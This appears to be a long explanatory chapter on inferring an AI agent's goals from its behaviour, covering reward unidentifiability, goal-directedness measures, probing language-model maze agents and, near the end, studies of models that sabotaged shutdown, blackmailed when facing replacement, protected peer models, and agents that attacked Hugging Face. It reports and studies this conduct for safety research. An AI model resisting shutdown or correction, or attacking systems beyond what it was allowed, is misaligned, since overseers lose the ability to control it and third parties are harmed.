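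The paper proves that the first kind of training can produce the wrong goal if the revealing situations are rare enough, and that the second kind is robust to this problem. But if the training levels include no revealing situations, both goals earn the same reward on every training level, so neither kind of training can favour the right one.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Some reward functions produce the same behaviour however many levels the agent plays. This is a basic problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from observed choices. The simplest case, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000, is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the one the agent follows.

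Any other constant reward has the same effect if all runs last equally long. If they don't, the constant matters, which is why one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents could learn to survive from a fixed reward per step.

An explainer can reject a constant reward because it fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing. It is harder to reject a reward function that makes exactly the same predictions as the true one. Anyone can produce such a function by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changing the reward for moving from s to s′:

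new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential is zero once a run has ended. Suppose an agent can walk down a corridor to a coin worth 10 or take a nearby gem worth 5, and either one ends the run. The discount γ is 0.9, and the potential is 20 in the corridor and zero at the starting point.

| Step | Old reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 18 |
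| Corridor to coin | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Start to gem | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The value of each route stays the same:

Coin, old rewards: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Coin, new rewards: 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9

Gem, old and new rewards: 5

The agent gains the corridor's potential on the way in and loses the same amount on the way out, so the corridor's potential cancels. If the starting point also had a potential, the value of both routes would fall by the same amount. The differences in value between actions therefore don't change, and neither does the best policy. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, even its mistakes don't help identify its goal, because their probability depends only on those differences.

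For someone explaining the agent's first move, though, the two reward functions give very different answers. Under the old rewards, the agent enters the corridor to get the coin. Under the new ones, it enters for the sake of the corridor and then pays to leave. (It doesn't stay, because each extra step in the corridor would cost it 2 points.)

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified which changes to a reward function can't be detected even with unlimited data. For example, if an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 10 for the first and 0 for the second produces the same choices as a reward of 5 for each.

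The table shows some of their results for an environment that stays the same. The data in the last two rows are a person's judgements of which of two runs is better, with occasional errors that follow the Boltzmann rule.

| Unlimited data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the actions an optimal agent might take | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best in every state |
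| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential-based terms, and how the reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Comparisons of whole runs | Potential-based terms with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible steps |

A judge's errors make comparisons between runs more informative because their frequency shows how much more the judge values one run than the other. With β = 1, a judge who prefers one run to another 73% of the time values it about 1 point more, since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal only which run was better. The size of the difference can be inferred this way only if the errors follow the Boltzmann rule, and Skalse and colleagues note that people rarely fit such models perfectly. Even then, the comparisons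 show what the judge values, which may differ from what the agent is pursuing.

Skalse and colleagues emphasise that the ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who wants a robot to copy an expert in the same environment can use any reward function that makes the same actions best. The ambiguity matters more when explaining an action, because "for the coin" and "for the corridor" can't both be right.

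The ambiguity also matters when the environment changes. In the example with two outcomes, suppose the first becomes 90% likely. The action is now worth 9 under one reward function but still 5 under the other, so the agent's choice might depend on which one it has. Skalse and colleagues prove that even small changes of this kind can make it impossible to narrow down the predictions for the affected actions.

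### Wanting the opposite and planning backwards

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair, made up of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into a policy. Any reward function can then fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For the agent that runs right in CoinRun, there are at least three possibilities:

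- It wants to go right, and it chooses the best action for that.
- It wants to avoid going right, and it always chooses the worst action for that.
- It has no preferences, and its planner outputs "go right" whatever the reward is.

The same ambiguity exists for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. The walker on the grid went right with probability 0.881 if it was heading for A and β was 1. If every value has the opposite sign and β is −1, the probability is the same because the minus signs cancel.

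A natural response is to prefer the simplest account, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

- Any pair that fits the agent can be used to calculate its policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
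- Some absurd pairs are hardly longer than the policy. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and nothing for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Another is the agent with no preferences.
- A sensible account of a human being has to say more than the policy does. It must specify which actions were mistakes and how large each bias was, and people disagree about both. It is therefore probably longer than the absurd accounts.

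We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account from its exact opposite, because negating both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program.

The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture supported by mostly qualitative arguments. It is also less convincing for simple machines than for people. The shortest description of the walker's policy might well be "take the shortest route to A", which already contains a plausible planner and goal. But the absurd accounts can include the same short program and treat it as a fixed habit, so the simplicity rule still doesn't determine which part of the program should count as the goal.

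### Watching the agent elsewhere

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a partial solution. They distinguish superficial ambiguity, such as doubling every reward, which changes the numbers but not the agent's preferences, from ambiguity that arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. An observer who can choose the environments can remove the second kind, and the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and the precision required. Their algorithm picks each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. In a simple maze, it did much better than methods that used a single environment.

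The coin and permeable-wall tests are informal versions of this approach. When nobody can search all the possible rewards, the approach depends on the observer to think of the goals worth testing. Moving the coin was a good way to test whether the agent was seeking the coin or the end of the level, but it couldn't show whether the agent was seeking the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues had to think of the wall as a possible goal before they could test it.

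Observing an agent in several environments cannot show whether it pursues a goal sensibly or wants the opposite and plans backwards, because both kinds of agent would act the same way in every environment. Ruling out the second possibility requires an assumption about the agent's rationality, for example that it chooses good actions more often than bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because no observation can establish them. They point out that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

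For most explanations, assuming that the agent plans well does little harm. If an agent reliably runs to the right, we would hardly say that it "wants" to stay on the left but plans badly, even though that explanation predicts the same behaviour. The assumption matters more when the agent might simply be bad at something. If a person keeps missing the bus, an observer who assumes good planning will conclude that she wants to miss it, while one who allows for poor planning will conclude that she underestimates the walk. The two observers would then try to help her in opposite ways.

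### Editing the cheese-maze network

When several goals fit an agent's behaviour, researchers can also look inside the agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a neural network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 area in the top right corner of the maze.

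Mini and colleagues tested the network with cheese in other places, using about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. They conclude that the network has at least two goals, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. A single goal that trades off cheese against the corner might fit the same data.

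The researchers then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 grids of numbers, called channels. They inspected these by eye and found 11 in which the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their values with values from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though apparently not only, through the location of the cheese.

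Finally, the researchers raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, in a single channel. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

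These edits are stronger evidence than watching the network, because they show that a particular internal signal helps steer it. But they don't clearly separate the network's goal from its estimate of where the cheese is. In another test, Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, but the edit often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. An edit that changed the goal should make the network avoid or disregard cheese that it still detects.

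### How well does any goal fit?

An observer can also ask whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their answer on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well a goal predicts an agent's actions with how well random guessing does:

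MEG = average of [ln P(action | goal) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]

The prediction comes from a version of the Boltzmann rule with the best-fitting β. If the agent makes several decisions, their scores are added together. The result is the average weight of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than behaving randomly.

In the paper's main example, cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80% of the time:

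MEG = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it.

If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score any candidate achieves. The best-fitting candidate may not be the goal the agent was built to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid with a cliff. When they extended the goal area from one square to three, an optimal agent's score for its true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, but the best candidate their search found still scored about 34. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its route better than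 the true one.

Mistakes can widen this gap. When an agent took a random action 10% of the time, the true reward function scored only 2.4, while another scored 26.1. This is probably because the agent was just as likely to move randomly near the cliff as elsewhere, whereas under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes that lose a lot of reward should be rare.

### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule always divides a probability of 1 among the listed goals, so the best goal on a bad list can look almost certain. MEG has the advantage that it can give every goal a low score. Low scores for all of them might mean that the agent has no goal or that the right one isn't on the list.

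Suppose the mouse wants warmth and always goes to a heater. If the heater is equally likely to be on either side, regardless of where the cheese is, the mouse goes towards the cheese half the time. It scores zero for cheese, although it would score 0.69 for warmth. If the heater is instead on the same side as the cheese 80% of the time, the score for cheese rises to 0.19, the same as for a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes. A moderate score can therefore mean that the agent pursues a listed goal imperfectly or that it consistently pursues a goal that isn't on the list.

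Langosco and colleagues' formal test of whether an agent has a goal avoids this problem by treating every accessible square in a 20 × 20 grid as a possible goal. The test compares the explanation that the agent was heading for one of these squares with the explanation that it was following a simple rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. When an agent went to the place where its goal used to be, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 7%. The researchers had scripted these runs, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

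A longer list of candidate goals can also make the result meaningless. If the list includes "do exactly what I did", every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. This is the same absurd reward function as in the simplicity argument. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by scoring goals about the agent's surroundings rather than its actions. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

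"Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests applying MEG to goals defined by a network's internal activations, which could add candidate goals that no person would have listed. Even then, a goal defined by activations close to the output could fit the behaviour perfectly without explaining it, because those activations largely determine the action.

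## Comparing beliefs, values and actions in a language model

Suppose a language model steers a character through a maze and walks it into a wall. An observer can't tell from that step alone which of three explanations is right. The model's goal might be somewhere other than the exit, its belief about the character's position might be wrong, or it might have the right goal and belief and still choose a bad move.

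Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They estimate what situation the model believes it is in and how much it values each situation it could move to, then check whether its action fits both. Their agent is GPT-OSS-20B, the small model that was best at recognising goals among the four tested. They build on *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), who studied the same model in similar mazes.

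### Keys that open nothing

In both studies the model receives the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and answers "up", "down", "left" or "right". Arghal and colleagues first compared its moves with the shortest route to the goal. In grids 7 cells wide, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, and in grids 15 cells wide, 78.7% were. Adding walls also lowered accuracy, from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent with limited skill that was trying to reach the goal would behave this way.

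The researchers then added a key, which the model picks up by moving onto its cell.

| Grid | Use of the key | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Opens the door | Reached the goal every time, with 98.7% of moves on a shortest route |
| No door | None | Took the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it |
| Two equally short routes, one with a key | None | Took the key in 67.3% of runs |

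The useless key evidently attracted the model. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is that the prompt for these grids included the rule that the model must pick up a key before it can open a door, even when the grid had no door. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol and removing the rule would help to show whether the training data or the prompt mattered.

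Taking the route with the key is also weak evidence of a second goal, because it took the model no extra moves. The wasted moves in the grid without a door are better evidence, since an agent whose only aim was to reach the goal had no reason to make them. The model also reached the goal slightly less often when one of the two routes had a key (71.4% against 75.5% without), but this difference could easily be due to chance, with only about 100 runs each.

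### Reading a map from the activations

These tests judge every move by the true grid, but a wrong move can still make sense if the model represents the grid incorrectly. To find out how the model represents the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a piece of information from a neural network's internal activations. Their main probe takes the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt and the coordinates of a cell, and predicts what is in that cell. Repeating this for every cell produces a map of the grid.

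The probe labelled roughly 70% of cells correctly. It usually placed the character and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it missed many walls. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with different weights, labelled 39% correctly in grids 11 cells wide.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

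Their figures for the opposite case weaken this conclusion. In the largest grids, about 13% of all moves were right only on the decoded map, but another 13% were right only on the true grid. In the smallest grids, the figures were about 1% and 9%. If the model were acting on the decoded map, few of its moves should be right only on the true grid, so some of the errors in the map probably come from the probe rather than the model. The researchers got a better fit by allowing up to ten candidate positions for the character and the goal, but this also makes a bad move more likely to count as a good one.

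Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Using activations from before the model reasoned, it got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing five moves at random. With activations from after the model reasoned, accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5%, but accuracy for five or more moves fell. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts what the activations represent from the wider layout towards the immediate choice.

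They call the decoded moves a plan, but the prompt contains only the current grid, so the model has to work out each move afresh rather than follow an earlier plan. The probe may instead be predicting the moves from the goal's position. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models write stories, similarly notes that information about the future in a model's activations may reflect anticipation or just be useful for the current prediction.

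Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for combining behavioural tests with probes. An agent can have the goal but fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with a different goal can behave well when that is useful to it. Their probes help mainly with the first problem. They decode the location of the goal square, but a model with the goal of avoiding that square would also need to represent its location.

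### Splitting a bad move into two losses

Okcu and colleagues add an estimate of what the model values. They use a single 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. A state consists of the character's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. A separate probe estimates each of the three parts. They multiply the probes' probabilities and remove impossible combinations to get a probability for every state, which they use as their estimate of the model's belief.

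The values come from one-step inverse reinforcement learning, which gives each state s a value g(s), a weighted sum of the model's activations in that state. The method assumes that the model chooses moves by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to the value of the state each move leads to.

The method adjusts the weights to make the model's observed moves as probable as possible. It is "one-step" because it compares only the four next states and never simulates a whole route.

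Suppose the model is moving along a corridor towards an opening above it that leads to the goal. The probes give a 70% probability that the character is directly below the opening and a 30% probability that it is one cell short. The table gives the value of the next state for two possible moves. (Going up one cell short of the opening means hitting the wall and staying put.)

| Move | Below the opening (70%) | One cell short (30%) | Expected value |
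|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Right | 6 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Whichever is better in each place | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

Say the model goes right. An agent that knew its position could have expected 9.4, so the expected regret is 9.4 − 6.6 = 2.8. Okcu and colleagues split this into two parts. With g(s, a) as the value of the state that action a leads to from s, and E as the average over the states the character might be in:

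R = max E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)] = 8.8 − 6.6 = 2.2

I = E[max g(s, a′)] − max E[g(s, a′)] = 9.4 − 8.8 = 0.6

Here a is the action taken, and each maximum is over all available actions a′. R is the belief-action gap, the value the model lost by not choosing the best action given its estimated belief. I is the value of knowing the true state, the value the model could have gained by finding out its location before choosing. If the model had gone up, R would have been zero and I would still have been 0.6.

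The belief-action gap is an action contribution whose baseline is the best available action, so the action taken can never be better than the baseline.

### The gap before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues analysed 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately. Entropy measures how widely the decoded belief spreads over the possible states, so higher entropy means more uncertainty.

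| Average, before → after reasoning | All 3,194 decisions | 762 decisions in states new to the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.384 → 0.472 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 → 2.085 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, even though those beliefs had become less certain. In new states, the probe found the character's exact position in 13.1% of cases, down from 34.8%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent without giving the model a clearer picture of its situation.

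The model's uncertainty about its position is odd, because the prompt shows that position. The probes read only three tokens, while the model can refer back to the grid at any time. In 15 states, the researchers asked the model directly whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and it was right every time. The probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The rising uncertainty may therefore mean only that those three tokens contain less information about the grid once the model has nearly finished choosing.

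Errors in the probes can create a gap. If the model in the corridor correctly represented that it was one cell short of the opening, going right was the best move and the gap of 2.2 came entirely from probe errors.

Okcu and colleagues also report results for the 2,465 decisions in which every probe was correct both before and after reasoning. The gap fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in these cases. This does not rule out probe errors, because the probes rarely found the exact position in new states, so at least 95% of these decisions must have been in states they had trained on. A probe can learn to recognise the activations for those states, so its success there is weak evidence of what the model believed.

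### Values that predict actions poorly

The inferred values are a bigger problem. In states they had not been fitted to, they correctly predicted 29.2% of the moves the model chose before reasoning and 45.2% of those it chose after. Random guessing among the four available moves would get 25%. The moves chosen before reasoning were also very unevenly distributed, so always guessing the most common one might well have beaten 29.2%.

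Poor predictions directly affect the gap. If the state is known, the Boltzmann rule makes the gap the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the value model assigned to its most probable action and the probability it assigned to the action the language model took. An average gap of 0.467 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6, and 0.268 to about 1.3. Okcu and colleagues interpret this difference as a failure to act on values, but it could equally be a failure to infer the values correctly.

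A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more consistent behaviour. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and if one set had been nearly flat, its gap would have been close to zero whatever the model did. Calculating the gap for randomly chosen moves under each set of values would show how much of the drop came from the values themselves. The researchers checked that the gap still fell when they changed β, but refitting the values with a different β mostly rescales them, so this check could hardly have failed.

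The method also makes two conflicting assumptions about what the model knows. It infers the values as if the model knew the true state, then calculates the gap as if it had only the uncertain belief from the probes. This conflict matters because, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains, the same choice fits different values if the agent has different beliefs. This is another reason a goal may not be identifiable from behaviour. That paper uses the probabilities a model reports when asked to infer what the model values.

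As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to a planner's moves instead of the model's. In a separate experiment with four rooms, this raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0% with the same activations. They conclude that the activations rank the moves better than the model's behaviour does. The result also shows that the fitting method can work when an agent chooses consistently. But a planner never makes mistakes, so its moves are easier to predict than those of an agent that sometimes does.

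Simply assuming that the model wanted to reach the goal would probably predict its moves better than the inferred values do. While the model was reasoning, the move it preferred was on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. In the earlier study's grids with a locked door, nearly all its moves were on a shortest route. An observer who made this assumption should therefore do considerably better than 45.2%. If so, part of the gap arises because the model never had the values inferred for it.

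The gap is easier to interpret when the values are known. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had already used the term "belief-action gap" for models playing games with stated payoffs, such as a simplified form of poker. Probes usually estimated hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models did when asked. Acting optimally on the beliefs the probes decoded would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. This calculation doesn't require inferring the models' values, but it assumes they were trying to maximise their payoffs, as instructed.

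Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models preferred certain action letters, which explained part of their poor play. A similar habit may have affected the model's moves in the maze. Before reasoning, the model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 66% when that move was "right", but only 14% when it was up or down. Inverse reinforcement learning would have to treat a habit of answering "right" as a preference for cells on the right, and any part of the habit that this preference couldn't explain would add to the gap.

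Researchers don't need to decode a model's estimates if the model writes them down. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the model Gemma 2 27B had to calculate a score for each available action and then take the highest-scoring one. Its reasoning was correct 89% of the time. The researchers could measure what they call the "knowing-doing gap" by checking whether each action matched the scores, without guessing what the model believed or valued.

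### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's preferences changed as it reasoned. They interrupted 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each and made the model choose a move. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the model clearly announced its choice in the written reasoning. Its preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

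We can tell only in hindsight whether the model had settled on a move. Even when it gave a move more than 90% probability, there was a 9% chance that it would later prefer another. Interrupting the model also shows which move it would choose if it had to stop reasoning, but it may not have already decided on that move.

Other tasks give similar results. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B reached its final answer after 43% to 68% of its reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They also altered a fifth of the numbers in its reasoning on hard mathematics problems. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when the altered numbers came after the answer had settled, and 61% of the time when they came before. How early a model settles may also depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues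 (2026) could read larger models' final answers from their activations especially early on easy factual questions, but found more signs of real deliberation on difficult ones. An explainer should therefore be careful about citing reasons that appear late in a model's reasoning, because the model may already have chosen its answer.

When the model's preferred move in the maze changed, its answers about the grid rarely did. At each point, the researchers asked the model whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether the character had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the model started or stopped answering one of these questions correctly in only 14 of those cases. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

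Those three cases are the clearest examples of information that failed to guide an action. But the researchers asked the questions separately from the decision, and a direct question may have drawn the model's attention to a wall it had overlooked. Most other bad moves can be explained without a gap between information and action. None of the six questions was about the route, and a person can know everything about the neighbouring cells and still misjudge which route is shorter.

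### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use to make a decision. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

Okcu and colleagues first changed the reasoning text by combining the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move. The model then gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much reasoning they borrowed, compared with 13% to 17% for the move from the grid's original decision. The text clearly affects the choice. But about two thirds of the sentences the model writes before settling on a move describe the grid, so borrowed reasoning may change the model's belief about its position as well as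 what it decides to do.

Another test added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if its probability for the move it eventually made was below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. This shows that the model is easily swayed by claims in its reasoning, which is a reason not to treat that reasoning as a record of stable goals.

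Changing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues chose the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could measure fairly accurately how decided the model was. They used steering, adding a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. A pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations for those tokens with activations from another decision worked better, but produced the intended move only 20.8% of the time.

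This demonstration is weaker than it first appears, because the probe read how decided the model was, whereas the steering tried to change which move it chose. The experiment therefore did not show that a signal that accurately identified the move had no effect. The model could also still draw on the rest of its reasoning, which supported the original move. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be using the information in a way their edits failed to control. They had no steering pattern known to work on this model, so they couldn't check how well steering could have done.

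Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence in *Decodability is Not Causality* that information can be decodable from a model without being used by it. They studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features and ranked these by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

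Arghal and colleagues also tested the maze model's beliefs more directly. They replaced its activations for the original grid with activations from a grid where the character or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in every layer at once always changed it. However, replacing the grid's activations in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so the result confirms that the model uses the grid but doesn't show that it uses the map the probe reads.

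Probes have passed this kind of test in smaller networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded plans from an agent trained to play Sokoban and found that changing those plans inside the network also changed the agent's behaviour. A decoded plan that affects behaviour in this way can help explain a move.

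## Judging the motives of language model agents after an incident

When an agent does something alarming, investigators have to infer its goal from what it did, what it wrote and any reruns they can still do. In 2025, researchers who disagreed about why some language models had interfered with a shutdown could repeat the situation thousands of times. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the outside investigators could not run the main model.

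### Surviving or finishing the maths

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to allow it.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, suggested that a model that resisted shutdown may have been trying to finish its task, although its behavior looked like a wish to survive. The user had told the model to keep asking for problems until there were none left, then submit its answers. It could not submit anything if it accepted the shutdown.

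Both goals fit the original behaviour, because a model that has been shut down can neither survive nor do maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore looked for situations where the goals would lead to different actions, much as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each situation.

| Situation | If it wants to survive | If it wants to do what the user asked | Complied |
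|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | Resists | May resist, to finish the maths | 7% |
| User asks it in advance to allow a shutdown | Resists | Resists less often | 84% |
| User says that allowing the shutdown comes first | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | Resists harder | Complies | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths | Resists | Complies | 100% |

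OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations.

The 7% compliance rate makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. The model often tried to submit its answers early or save them instead, which Palisade would not have counted as sabotage.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested a further complication. It sometimes wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge and the real puzzle was to get around it. This happened in 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions and in 89% of those with the advance request. As a share of all runs, non-compliance with this suspicion fell from about 31% to 14%, while non-compliance without it fell from 62% to 2%. So the request removed nearly all the ordinary resistance,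 and most of what remained came from a model that suspected a puzzle. (Gemini itself classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.)

The clearest instructions both put the shutdown first and told the model to keep requesting problems. The second instruction was there because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from a clearer explanation of how to comply.

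These results are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in this environment. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But a model with a weak preference for survival would also comply every time if it cared more about following instructions, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge. To detect a weak preference, researchers could let the model choose between two equally good ways to finish its task, only one of which ends in a shutdown.

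### An instruction that should have been clear

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, with less success. The firmest version in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* told the model that it must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still sometimes resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and found that it worked less well than theirs.

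They took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends on how the instructions are worded. It does, but "ambiguity" is a poor name for the cause, because Palisade's sentence makes clear which instruction comes first. The models may have been unsure about something else, such as whether the notice was real.

Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Its title attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, which is close to Rajamanoharan and Nanda's view. But one result is hard to explain if the models were merely trying to rank their instructions. They obeyed the instruction to allow a shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt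 more weight, so models that ranked their instructions carefully should have obeyed it more often there.

A one-week replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, leaves open whether resistance would return under more pressure if the instructions stayed clear.

Readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post also disputed how much the motive matters. One argued that the model had worked out that it couldn't finish its task if switched off, and that this reasoning is what makes AI systems dangerous. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so a model could resist shutdown in every new task without valuing survival for its own sake. One of the two researchers replied that instructions can limit a goal that they set, but not one that the model carries from one situation to the next. The two sides largely agreed that the model resisted shutdown to finish its task, but disagreed about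 whether a sentence in the prompt could keep controlling such behaviour as models improve.

Another reader pointed to an Anthropic experiment that removed the conflict by giving the models no assigned goal and a replacement with the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects cases in which models protected other models from shutdown, which a wish for their own survival would not explain.

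### Two unknowns instead of one

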